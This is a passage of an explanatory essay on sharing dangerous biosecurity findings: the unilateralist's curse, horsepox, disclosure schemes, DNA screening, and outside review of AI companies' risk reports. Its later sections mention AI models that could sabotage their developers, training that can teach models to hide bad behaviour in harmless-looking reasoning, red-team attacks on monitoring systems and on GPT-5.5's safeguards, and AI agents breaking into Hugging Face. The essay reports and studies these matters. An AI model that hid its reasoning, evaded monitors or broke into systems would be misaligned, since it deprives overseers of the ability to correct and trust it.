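| 5 years | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 15 years | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| 25 years | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| No repair possible | 20 | 30 | 20 |

Publicising the design does more harm than silence only if the repair takes more than 20 years. Telling defenders privately is never worse than either choice, as long as they keep the secret and can work as quickly as they could in public. Neither condition is certain, especially if the repair needs public money.

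People in the field disagree about the guide. Alexanian, replying to the same Effective Altruism Forum post, said that some colleagues would prefer explicit rules to relying on people to intervene in conversations. Others think the guide encourages too much secrecy and deference. More cautious colleagues might object that urging so much care draws attention to the existence of dangerous information.

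### When one person decides for everyone

The guide also warns that even if 24 people keep a dangerous idea to themselves, a 25th can still spread it irreversibly. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) showed how this can happen even when all of them want what is best for everyone. The *unilateralist's curse* is that when many people can each take an irreversible step alone, the one who most overestimates its value decides for all of them. Something similar happens at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

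If N people judge independently, and each has a probability p of wrongly thinking that a harmful disclosure is safe, the chance that at least one of them discloses is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose 25 people each have a 5% chance of making this mistake. The chance that all 25 avoid it is 0.95^25, or about 28%, so there is a 72% chance that at least one discloses. With five people that chance would be 23%, and with 100 it would be over 99%.

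The 72% is too high if people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose one harmful finding in ten looks so innocent that each person has a 41% chance of misjudging it, and a 1% chance of misjudging each of the others. The average chance of error is still 5%, but the chance that somebody discloses falls to about 30%. Most of the errors now fall on the same few findings, so colleagues are less likely to catch them.

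A person can allow for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone, by asking what it would mean if she were the only one willing to act. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high her estimate of a step's value should be before she acts, using a simple model where the typical error in such estimates is 1. If only she could act, she should do so when her estimate is above zero. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1. They doubt that many people could do this calculation in real life, where values are rarely so easy to measure.

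### Horsepox

In 2016, David Evans's team at the University of Alberta made a horsepox virus from manufactured DNA. Horsepox doesn't make people ill, but a similar approach might let someone recreate its relative smallpox, which the world eradicated about 40 years ago. The American company Tonix paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. According to Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, the CDC had natural samples of horsepox but would not let the team use them commercially. Two leading journals rejected the paper. *PLOS One* published it in January 2018, after its own committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

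A month later, Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He imagined 100 scientists, all acting in good faith, who separately consider making the virus. The work goes ahead if even one of them decides in favour.

Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, say that they told the World Health Organization about their plans, got their university's approval, had lawyers review the legislation and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. But none of these steps was a decision by the scientists who could have done the same work. Even if US rules had applied, they would not have required a security review, because horsepox wasn't on the list of covered germs and the funding was private.

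Submitting a paper to one journal after another can create the same problem. If each journal had a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a dangerous paper, an author who tried three would have a 49% chance of getting it published. The horsepox paper may not be an example, since Lentzos doesn't say that the first two journals rejected it on security grounds.

It is also unclear whether publication was a mistake. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found weak scientific support for the vaccine and an even weaker business case. Thomas Inglesby argued in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that the paper would be useful to a group trying to make smallpox. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, thought the paper made no major difference to the chance of smallpox returning, but he had a stake in the question as its academic editor (Coyne 2018, *Horsepox*).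 Noyce and Evans said talented scientists didn't need their instructions and that the work still required advanced training and facilities that few people have. If they are right, publication may not have led to much harm, even though the case has the structure of the unilateralist's curse.

Critics and reporters then had to make a similar choice about whether to explain the danger publicly. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, says that media coverage spelled out what the published methods implied and so spread the hazard further. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours had decided to publicise the risk because it was getting too little attention and governments could do something about it. The publicity didn't last. According to Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, no one seemed to notice when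 Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had made another relative of smallpox.

### What consulting others can fix

Consulting even a few people can help a great deal if they judge independently. Suppose each of the 25 people in the earlier example asks two colleagues before disclosing, and goes ahead if either agrees. If each colleague also has an independent 5% chance of error, the chance of a harmful disclosure falls from 72% to about 12%. But if each colleague has a 50% chance of sharing the person's mistake, perhaps because they trained together, it falls only to about 62%.

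Requiring everyone to agree would create the opposite problem. If 25 people could each veto a useful disclosure, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that somebody blocked it would be 72%. A majority vote avoids both problems, provided that the voters don't share the same mistakes. The 2016 version of Bostrom and colleagues' paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, points out that the result may be skewed if only those who could take the step are allowed to vote, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the skills to take it.

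Consulting others about a secret is especially hard because people who have found the same thing may not know about each other, and asking around would spread it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining how a majority of those who could disclose the secret would vote, and acting on that. Someone can do this alone, though people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. Bakerlee and Alexanian ask anyone with a concern to contact them without giving the details, so that they can arrange a more secure way to talk.

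Critics reply that people already face plenty of pressure to conform. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists people who did good by defying those around them, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have been beneficial overall. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most others with access to the papers would presumably have objected.

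Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where society has no safeguards to catch mistakes. By contrast, a chemist who wrongly thinks a new drug is promising does little harm, because later trials will probably reveal the problem. Dangerous biological findings often meet all three conditions, so the historical examples are a weaker argument for publishing them than for dissent in general.

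### A short list of approved measures

Deferring to a group before acting doesn't require agreeing with it, or as Bostrom and colleagues put it, "comply in action, defy in thought". This is difficult for newcomers to biosecurity who can't find out the group's reasons. The researcher who complained of a "gospel" of approved projects thought many other promising defences existed and that even experienced people seemed reluctant to explore them. The post's writer said she herself had started working on respirators out of deference.

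People may also choose these projects because they are easy to talk about. One commenter preferred far-UVC partly because it involved few secrets, and worried that more sensitive work might do more good. The commenter also noted that junior researchers who work on secret projects may have nothing to show a future employer. So the number of people working on respirators and lamps is poor evidence that these are the best defences, though it is no evidence against them either.

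A newcomer can check what a respirator costs and how well it filters, and can use the imaginary virus to look for weaknesses. It is harder to find out whether something missing from the list would work better, since the answer may depend on threats that nobody will describe. The guide's advice to consult senior people may not help much, because the three contacts it offers may already favor the precautions it recommends, which are respirators, better indoor air and adaptable vaccines. Bakerlee helped to write the guide, Snyder-Beattie's team produced *The Four Pillars*, and Alexanian also helped to write the guide but doesn't award grants.

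## How can institutions pool findings without publishing them?

A scientist who finds something dangerous can tell a few trusted colleagues, but they may have no way to act on it. If she publishes, the finding will reach people who could misuse it as well as people who could help. Institutions can try to avoid both problems by bringing scattered findings to people who can act on them, while adding as few people as possible who might leak or misuse them.

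Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who hears of a finding has a 10% chance of thinking of a defence and a 1% chance of leaking the finding, independently of the others.

| People who know | Chance that somebody thinks of a defence | Chance that somebody leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 50 | over 99% | 39% |

If a leak would do twice as much harm as a defence would prevent, the best number of people to tell is about 17. Beyond that, each extra person adds more risk than help. An institution can improve on these odds by choosing people who are likely to help, or by giving each of them only the part they need. The main arrangements differ in what they reveal and to whom:

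| Arrangement | What people submit | Who sees it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before disclosure | Answers about a research project | Managers, sometimes outside experts | A decision about what to publish |
| Coordinated disclosure | A flaw | Whoever can repair it | A repair, then a public account |
| Tiered access | Data, methods or software | Approved applicants | More detail for some people than for others |
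| Cryptographic screening | Dangerous DNA sequences | As few people as possible | A yes or no for each DNA order |
| Private set intersection | Two lists of findings | Only each list's owner | The number of findings in common |
| Advice line | A question | An adviser | Advice about whom to tell |

### Review before disclosure

Atanda and colleagues designed their procedure for RAND's own biosecurity projects, though they hope other institutions will adapt it. A project leader fills in a ten-question form along with the research proposal, usually in less than half an hour. The questions cover whether the work is likely to produce an information hazard, who might exploit it, how much harm they could do, and what benefits the same information could bring. The team completes a second form, with 16 questions, within eight weeks of starting and no later than the project's midpoint. By then the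 team should have a better idea of what it may find. The team repeats both forms before publishing, in case something unexpected has turned up.

On the second form, the team scores the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5. The two scores give the project a position on a five-by-five grid, which managers use to place it in one of four groups:

| Risk group | What RAND recommends |
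|---|---|
| Low | Do the research and publish it |
| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish it without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Don't do the research |

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, for example, is in the intermediate group. Managers also consider the team's written answers and the expected benefits. When a case is unusually severe or hard to judge, they can convene an independent review entity, a panel of experts from inside and outside the organisation. The managers decide whether to convene the panel and whether to follow its advice, so it can't stop an institution that is determined to publish.

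The grid is least reliable for unlikely catastrophes, which matter most in biosecurity. Atanda and colleagues admit that a 0.01% chance of misuse and a 1% chance can get the same score. If misuse would kill a million people, the expected deaths are 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. They recommend calculating the expected harm directly in such cases. The team also averages its answers to several questions before making a further adjustment. Answers of 5, 1, 1 and 1 average only 2, so three reassuring answers can hide a very alarming one unless the adjustment corrects for it.

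The procedure also depends on the project leader's ability to foresee hazards. A leader who sees none can stop after the first question, which spares harmless projects a lot of paperwork but lets through any danger that neither the leader nor the managers recognise.

A review like this can identify a finding that RAND should share only with people who need it, but it doesn't determine who those people are or combine findings from different institutions. One member of RAND's expert panel warned that information is very difficult to control after it is given to the government, even on a need-to-know basis.

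### Telling whoever can repair the flaw

The obvious person to tell about a software flaw is usually the program's maker. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder reports the flaw privately, waits for a repair, and then publishes. Many finders set a deadline, often 90 days, and publish then even if the maker has done nothing. The deadline puts pressure on the maker, and other programmers can learn from the published flaw to avoid the same mistake. The arrangement fails if users don't install the repair, or if an attacker finds the flaw before the repair is ready.

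The safe waiting time depends on how quickly others could find the flaw. If an attacker has a hypothetical 0.1% chance of finding it each day, the chance over 90 days is 9%. At a hypothetical 1% a day, it is 60%. Linux developers began receiving duplicate reports daily in 2026, which suggests that AI tools have made long waits riskier for some kinds of flaw.

An AI developer can also restrict access to the tool that finds the flaws, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The selected partners could then search their own programs before attackers had anything as good. Only partners get this head start, and it lasts only until somebody else releases a comparable tool.

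Biologists can't simply copy coordinated disclosure, because it relies on people being able to act once they learn of a flaw. A software company can repair its program, other programmers can change how they write theirs, and users can often protect themselves cheaply in the meantime. Nobody maintains the human immune system this way, and a defence against one virus can take years to develop. A complete defence may be impossible, and protecting everyone until one exists could be enormously expensive. If a biologist published after 90 days, nearly everyone would still be vulnerable. Software disclosure practices such as demonstrating an attack to prove that it works and teaching others how to find more would therefore be much more dangerous in biology.

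Some biological defences do have a maker who can repair them, however. The software that screens DNA orders is one.

### A biological flaw with a software repair

In 2023, while preparing for a workshop on AI safety, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz worked with his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the biochemist David Baker to design altered versions of the toxin ricin using AI. They sent the sequences to four DNA companies to test whether the companies' screening would flag them. According to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), virtually all of the potentially harmful sequences passed.

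The team wrote a paper and took it to the workshop. Greg McKelvey, then responsible for biosecurity at the US National Security Council, advised them they probably shouldn't distribute it. As software researchers do, they kept the flaw confidential while they worked with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and officials on repairs. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work on tests and repairs within a two-year project. *Science* published the results in October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the repairs.

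This is a good example of private consultation followed by publication. The researchers told people who could repair the screening software, and published only once publication was less dangerous. They could do this because a few companies were able to make the repair. If the team had found a weakness in a vaccine, there might have been no comparable fix.

Nobody knows how dangerous the original flaw was. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, a later laboratory study whose abstract appears on the website of the DNA manufacturer Twist, points out that the original team had worked only on computers. A sequence that resembles a toxin to a computer may not produce a working one. Testing the altered toxins directly would have meant making them, so the later study used safe substitutes. Repairing the screening software before settling the question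 was still reasonable, because the repair was useful even if most of the designs would have failed.

### Tiered access

Besides publishing the repaired flaw, the team had to decide what to do with the data and computer code. It consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations, which disagreed. Some wanted everything published so that others could check and build on the work, while some preferred restraint.

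The team chose *tiered access*, releasing different levels of detail to different groups according to need and trustworthiness. Anyone can read the paper. A researcher who wants more applies to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, and states who they are, where they work and what they want to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the application. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy and get the tier of material they need. The tiers range from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.

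Here an outside body decides who gets the material, whereas the botulinum researchers of 2013 decided for themselves. The team also gave IBBIS an endowment to continue the work. It arranged for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes, and for material to become public when it is no longer dangerous. Microsoft believes that *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse such a scheme. Microsoft helped design the scheme, so its praise is not independent. There is no public record yet of how many applicants the committee has turned away or why.

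A committee will approve some dangerous applicants and refuse some honest ones. Suppose 1,000 people apply and five of them intend harm. If the committee approves 95% of the honest applicants and 10% of the dangerous ones, it will stop four or five dangerous people and refuse about 50 honest ones. That might be acceptable for the most sensitive software, but not for summaries that could do little damage. The number of tiers therefore matters, because with only "open" and "closed" the committee would have to apply the same strictness to everything.

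### Graded access to biological data

Some researchers want to apply the same idea to data that nobody has collected yet. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose sorting new biological data by what it could teach an AI model:

| Level | What the data could teach |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the things below. This covers the vast majority of biological data, which would stay open |
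| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals behave, such as which species they infect |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people behave, such as how easily they spread |
| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form |

They have some evidence that restricting data would limit what models can do. Two biological AI models performed worse on tasks about viruses because their developers had left certain viral data out of the training. When researchers trained one of the models further on viruses that infect people, its predictions improved. This also shows that someone with the data and a published model can undo the precaution, so the proposal focuses on keeping dangerous new data from becoming generally available. As Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*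 (2026) notes, nobody can recall such data once it is on the open internet.

Researchers could still study the restricted data inside a *trusted research environment*. They send their program to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a safety check leave it. English researchers already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, to study health records. Nobody has shown that this approach works for training large AI models, which needs much more computing power. A trained model may also contain the information the restrictions were meant to protect, so Bloomfield and colleagues would not let researchers take away models trained on the most hazardous data.

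The levels rest on Bloomfield and colleagues' assumption that a model needs data about how viruses behave, as well as their genetic sequences, to learn the most dangerous skills. This assumption could turn out to be wrong, and they acknowledge that some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone. If larger models can predict the most dangerous properties this way, restricting levels 3 and 4 would achieve less, and the levels would need revision. In a comment on similar proposals, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) calls it an open question whether controls on data about human diseases would be enough or would have to extend much further.

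During an outbreak, health agencies would want to share data about the new virus immediately, so Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any germ causing a significant outbreak. But if the germ were engineered, its data might also be unusually useful to someone who wanted to make another. Whoever runs the system would have to decide how to handle such data before an outbreak, because a committee might take a month to decide, which would be too late.

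Axios reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues write that a group of that size, at a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI. People can support such controls in general without agreeing on the framework's five levels. NTI's *A framework for managed access to biological AI tools*, based on interviews with more than 20 experts, applies the idea to AI tools as well. It recommends stricter access for riskier tools, but also that security should not exclude researchers unfairly. A committee that judges applicants by their university's reputation could easily exclude some unfairly.

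### A list that the screeners can't read

Under tiered access, somebody still reads the dangerous material. DNA screeners could avoid this, because they only need to know whether an order matches a dangerous sequence. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free service that checks orders without showing the DNA company the list of dangerous sequences or showing the people who run the database the order. In principle, this answers the complaint described earlier that the government keeps some dangerous sequences from the screeners.

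The company's software cuts each order into short pieces and scrambles them using a secret key. The database contains dangerous sequences scrambled the same way, so identical pieces still match even though nobody can read them. If the scrambling rule were public, someone could scramble every possible short piece and find which ones are in the database. SecureDNA keeps the key on separate servers, which help scramble the pieces without receiving them in readable form and limit how many they will process.

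No server has the whole key. In the example that Baum and colleagues give, any three of five servers can do the scrambling together, but any two reveal nothing about the key. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of getting into each server before the keys change. If those chances are independent, the chance of getting into at least three is about 1 in 100,000. But if one administrator's mistake would open all five, the chance could be close to 1%.

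SecureDNA passed more than 99% of the sequences in a test on 67 million letters of DNA that companies had made for routine customer orders. Every gene it would have refused was closely related to something on the list. A laboratory with permission to work on a listed germ can get an exemption from its biosafety officer, so a refusal needn't stop legitimate research.

Scientists who discover a new threat could add it to the list without revealing it to the people who run the servers, or even to the other scientists who contribute. Findings from many people would then protect the public although hardly anyone had read them. In 2024, however, every hazard on the list was already public, so SecureDNA had not yet handled a withheld finding this way. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues note in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) that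 a curator can still read the list. They also privately reported a weakness in its protection, and the developers have fixed the main part of it.

A hidden entry is also hard to correct. If a scientist wrongly lists a harmless sequence, customers may be refused it for years without anyone being able to explain why. The list only blocks orders, so it doesn't help vaccine developers, who need to understand a threat. It covers only orders placed with companies that use the service, and Baum and colleagues expect advances in protein design to make screening gradually less effective.

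### Counting what two groups have in common

Two groups with secret lists may want to know how many findings they share, since the capture-recapture formula needs only that number and the lengths of the lists. *Private set intersection* is a family of cryptographic methods for comparing lists without revealing the rest of them. One version uses the fact that raising a number to two powers gives the same result in either order:

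(x^a)^b = (x^b)^a

Each team turns its findings into numbers using a rule they have agreed on. Each then chooses a secret power, *a* for team A and *b* for team B. Whenever a team raises a number to its power, it divides the result by a prime number that both teams use and keeps only the remainder. This makes the powers very hard to work out when the numbers are large.

In a small example, *a* is 3, *b* is 5 and the prime is 23. Team A has findings 2 and 3, and team B has findings 2 and 5.

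| Owner and finding | After the owner's secret power | After both secret powers |
|---|---|---|
| Team A: 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Team A: 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Team B: 2 | 9 | 16 |
| Team B: 5 | 20 | 19 |

Team A sends 8 and 4 to team B, which raises them to its own power, shuffles the results and returns 12 and 16. Team B also sends 9 and 20, which team A turns into 16 and 19. Because 16 appears in both sets of results, team A knows that the teams share one finding, but the shuffling prevents it from knowing which. Anyone could undo the calculation with numbers this small, so real systems use enormous ones.

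The method works only if both teams describe the same danger in exactly the same way. That is easy for a DNA sequence but difficult for an idea. If the two teams in the earlier capture-recapture example had worded three of their five shared findings differently, their estimate would have risen from 60 dangers to 150. Teams could first agree on a catalogue of standard descriptions, but somebody would have to think of the dangers to write it, and the catalogue would be an information hazard.

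A dishonest team could also use the method to test guesses. If it adds a suspicion to its list and the number of matches rises from 5 to 6, it learns that the other team shares the suspicion. The teams can make this harder by comparing their lists only once and refusing to compare very short ones. Private set intersection therefore suits groups that trust each other to submit honest lists but don't trust each other with the findings.

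### Advice for people outside the circle

These arrangements are most useful to people who already belong to an institution. A student with a worrying idea may not know whom to ask. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* suggests a clearer manual, an adviser whom newcomers could text at any time, and a secure online forum whose moderators control who joins. Its writer presents these as quick ideas and asks readers for better ones. She points out that Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote their guide for reading groups, so it doesn't explain what people can safely put in a blog post or shared document, or discuss with a language model.

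An adviser who answers callers' questions could also connect people who have found the same thing without knowing about each other. If two callers raise the same concern, the adviser can ask each for permission to introduce them. But callers must reveal something in order to ask. They can begin with a general description, but the adviser may need details to give a useful answer.

A forum spreads information more widely. At the 1% chance of a leak per person in the first example, a forum with 300 members would have a 95% chance of at least one leak. It might still be a good place to compare strategies or discuss defences, as long as members kept the worst findings out of it. In the comments on the post, a grant-maker at Effective Giving, which advises donors, said that much of the field's secrecy comes from the time it takes to write things up and from organisations' worries about their public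 image and donor relations, rather than from information hazards. The grant-maker thought these obstacles would be easier to overcome. If so, people could share a good deal more without any new technology.

Atanda and colleagues cite critics who argue that the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which reviewed the H5N1 papers, was originally meant to give scientists technical help with difficult experiments. Scientists rarely consulted it, and it stopped offering such help after the H5N1 dispute. The critics recommend an independent authority that would advise scientists and let them report incidents without punishment. This protection matters because a scientist who may have to stop a project after reporting an alarming result has a reason to decide that the result isn't so alarming.

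### A single target

Pooling findings in one archive lets a thief steal all of them at once. Suppose 100 laboratories each hold one dangerous finding, and each has a 1% chance of a theft in any year. On average, thieves get one finding a year. If a single archive holds all 100 and has the same 1% chance, the average loss is still one finding a year, but a successful thief gets all 100, including every pair that might be more dangerous together. Nobody could have assembled most of those pairs from separate thefts.

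An archive can afford better protection than a small laboratory. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest recording who opens each file, limiting how much anyone can download, and planting decoy files that no legitimate user should need. Software can also flag unusual behaviour, though it will raise many false alarms until its operators know what normal use looks like. Splitting the material or the key between organisations, as SecureDNA does with its servers, prevents any single theft from exposing everything.

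The same trade-off arises for government data. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) recommends connecting federal agencies' biological data and replacing the agencies' incompatible agreements with a single set of tiered rules. Scientists could then combine facts that are now held separately, but so could an intruder who stole the password of someone with broad access, unless the agencies kept some of the barriers between their most sensitive collections.

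### A small circle of gatekeepers

Every arrangement gives somebody power over other people's work. RAND's managers decide what its researchers may publish, the IBBIS committee decides who can repeat an experiment, and a forum's moderators would decide whom to admit. A researcher refused by one of them may be able to try another, unless the same people control them all. Open Philanthropy, which had great influence over who entered the field, helped pay for both RAND's framework and SecureDNA. Both teams say that their funders had no influence over the research, and there is no sign otherwise. Still, a researcher who disagreed with Open Philanthropy's view of information hazards might struggle to find an institution that didn't depend on its funding.

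A restricted group can also miss things that outsiders would notice. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours thought the field restricts information too much because it wrongly assumes that a few people "from very similar backgrounds" will solve the problem. Another wanted ethicists and policy specialists to join the discussion, because researchers who talk only to each other can misjudge how large or imminent a risk is.

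In the first example, 20 people who thought independently had an 88% chance of finding a defence. If they had trained together and all thought alike, their chance as a group would be 10%, while the chance of a leak would still be 18%. Five independent thinkers would be more likely to find a defence and less likely to leak.

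## How can outsiders check what they are not allowed to read?

A committee that pools dangerous findings may tell a legislator that the risk is high and that a programme needs money. The legislator can't read the findings, so she has reason to share Thorstad's objection to claims that nobody will defend in detail. Pooling can even weaken her position, because few outsiders know enough to contradict a committee that holds all the evidence.

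An outsider can ask someone they trust to read the material for them. How much that helps depends on who chooses and pays the reviewer, and whether the reviewer may publish a disagreement.

### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

The US Department of Homeland Security finished its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006, to help the government divide its biodefence spending. At the department's request, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, then reviewed the assessment.

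In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the National Research Council's committee concluded that mathematical and statistical mistakes had corrupted DHS's results. It found the probability models needlessly complicated and more detailed than the data could support. It also objected that DHS had not treated terrorists as intelligent adversaries, who change their plans when defences change.

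An example with invented numbers shows why this last point matters. Suppose that, in a model, attackers have an 80% chance of using germ A, which would do 100 units of harm, and a 20% chance of using germ B, which would do 90. The expected harm is 98 units. A vaccine that prevents 90% of the harm from A seems to reduce this to 26, a drop of 73%. But attackers who hear about the vaccine will switch to B and do 90 units of harm, so the real drop is about 8%.

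A statistician could find mistakes like these without knowing which germs the letters stand for. DHS might therefore have received the criticism much sooner if it had published its method and withheld the data, though attackers can learn what a government worries about even from its method. Two years and eight months passed between the assessment and the public review.

DHS chose the Council and paid for the study. The Council chose the committee members for their expertise and, according to its *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements*, "with regard for appropriate balance". DHS received the draft in January 2008 for a security check, and the review came out that September. DHS (2008) wrote a technical reply in the meantime. On a DHS web page that carried the review, it also promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", though it would decide which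 ones qualified. Even so, the Council publicly told a paying client that its results were wrong, which is good evidence of independence.

### Reading an AI company's unredacted reports

AI companies are now running the most active trial of this kind of review. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic removed some passages before publication, but let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the full text.

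In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked what subjects the redacted passages covered and whether Anthropic had given accurate reasons for removing them. It also asked whether Anthropic had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether anything missing affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR approved of the redactions. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned differences between models, including how much more computation was used to train the newer ones. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of this but could not verify them.

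METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning a model writes before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning, which makes bad behaviour harder to spot. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether their answers would match. It could interview only one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

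METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) deals with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR reported that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the safety passage also concerned Anthropic's own security. It thought that publishing any of the five would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. Readers still can't see the passages, but they know how many were removed, roughly why, and that an outside reviewer thinks they make little difference.

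METR's most critical review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in key fields and was not very close to doing so. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The review says that five employees had at first given less reassuring answers. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and one never directly answered the question. The most reassuring answer on the form was "less than 50%", so 15 employees who each believed there was a 40% chance would have produced the same result as 15 who believed there was a 1% chance.

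METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the company, such as its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of science. Anyone could have watched for such reports, though finding the miscounted answer required access to the survey.

Anthropic had the right to veto both 2026 reviews but didn't use it. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if a veto had kept it from appearing.

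A reviewer who reads everything a company knows may still miss what the company hasn't noticed. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic revised an earlier judgement about chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier, software that detects dangerous requests. METR had not reviewed that part of the earlier report. Attacking a safeguard can reveal problems that reading about it would not. METR's *Updates* records that a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October also found weaknesses.

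The reviewer also has to test the version that the company will use. Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version. The public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

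### Reviewers inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, and spent six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Access is of limited use to reviewers who don't have time to read what they receive. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI.)

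That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. By 15 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

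Anthropic compares this arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't send its examiners away. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six evaluators may not share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects the company's secrets, but leaves fewer people able to notice a mistake.

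Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate a company with which they have other significant business.

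| Review | Who chose the reviewer | Who pays | Can the reviewer publish a disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, 2008 | DHS chose the Council, which chose the committee | DHS | Yes, after a security check |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic, March and May 2026 | Anthropic | METR | Yes, unless Anthropic used its veto |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic | METR | Yes, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
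| Accenture inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Only under more limited rights than METR's |

METR takes no payment for this work, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies have given it access and free use of their models. Even without pay, a reviewer can want to be invited back. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could do other work, but it would lose the access that makes its opinion valuable.

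OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four research groups as the company's first assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the conditions. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

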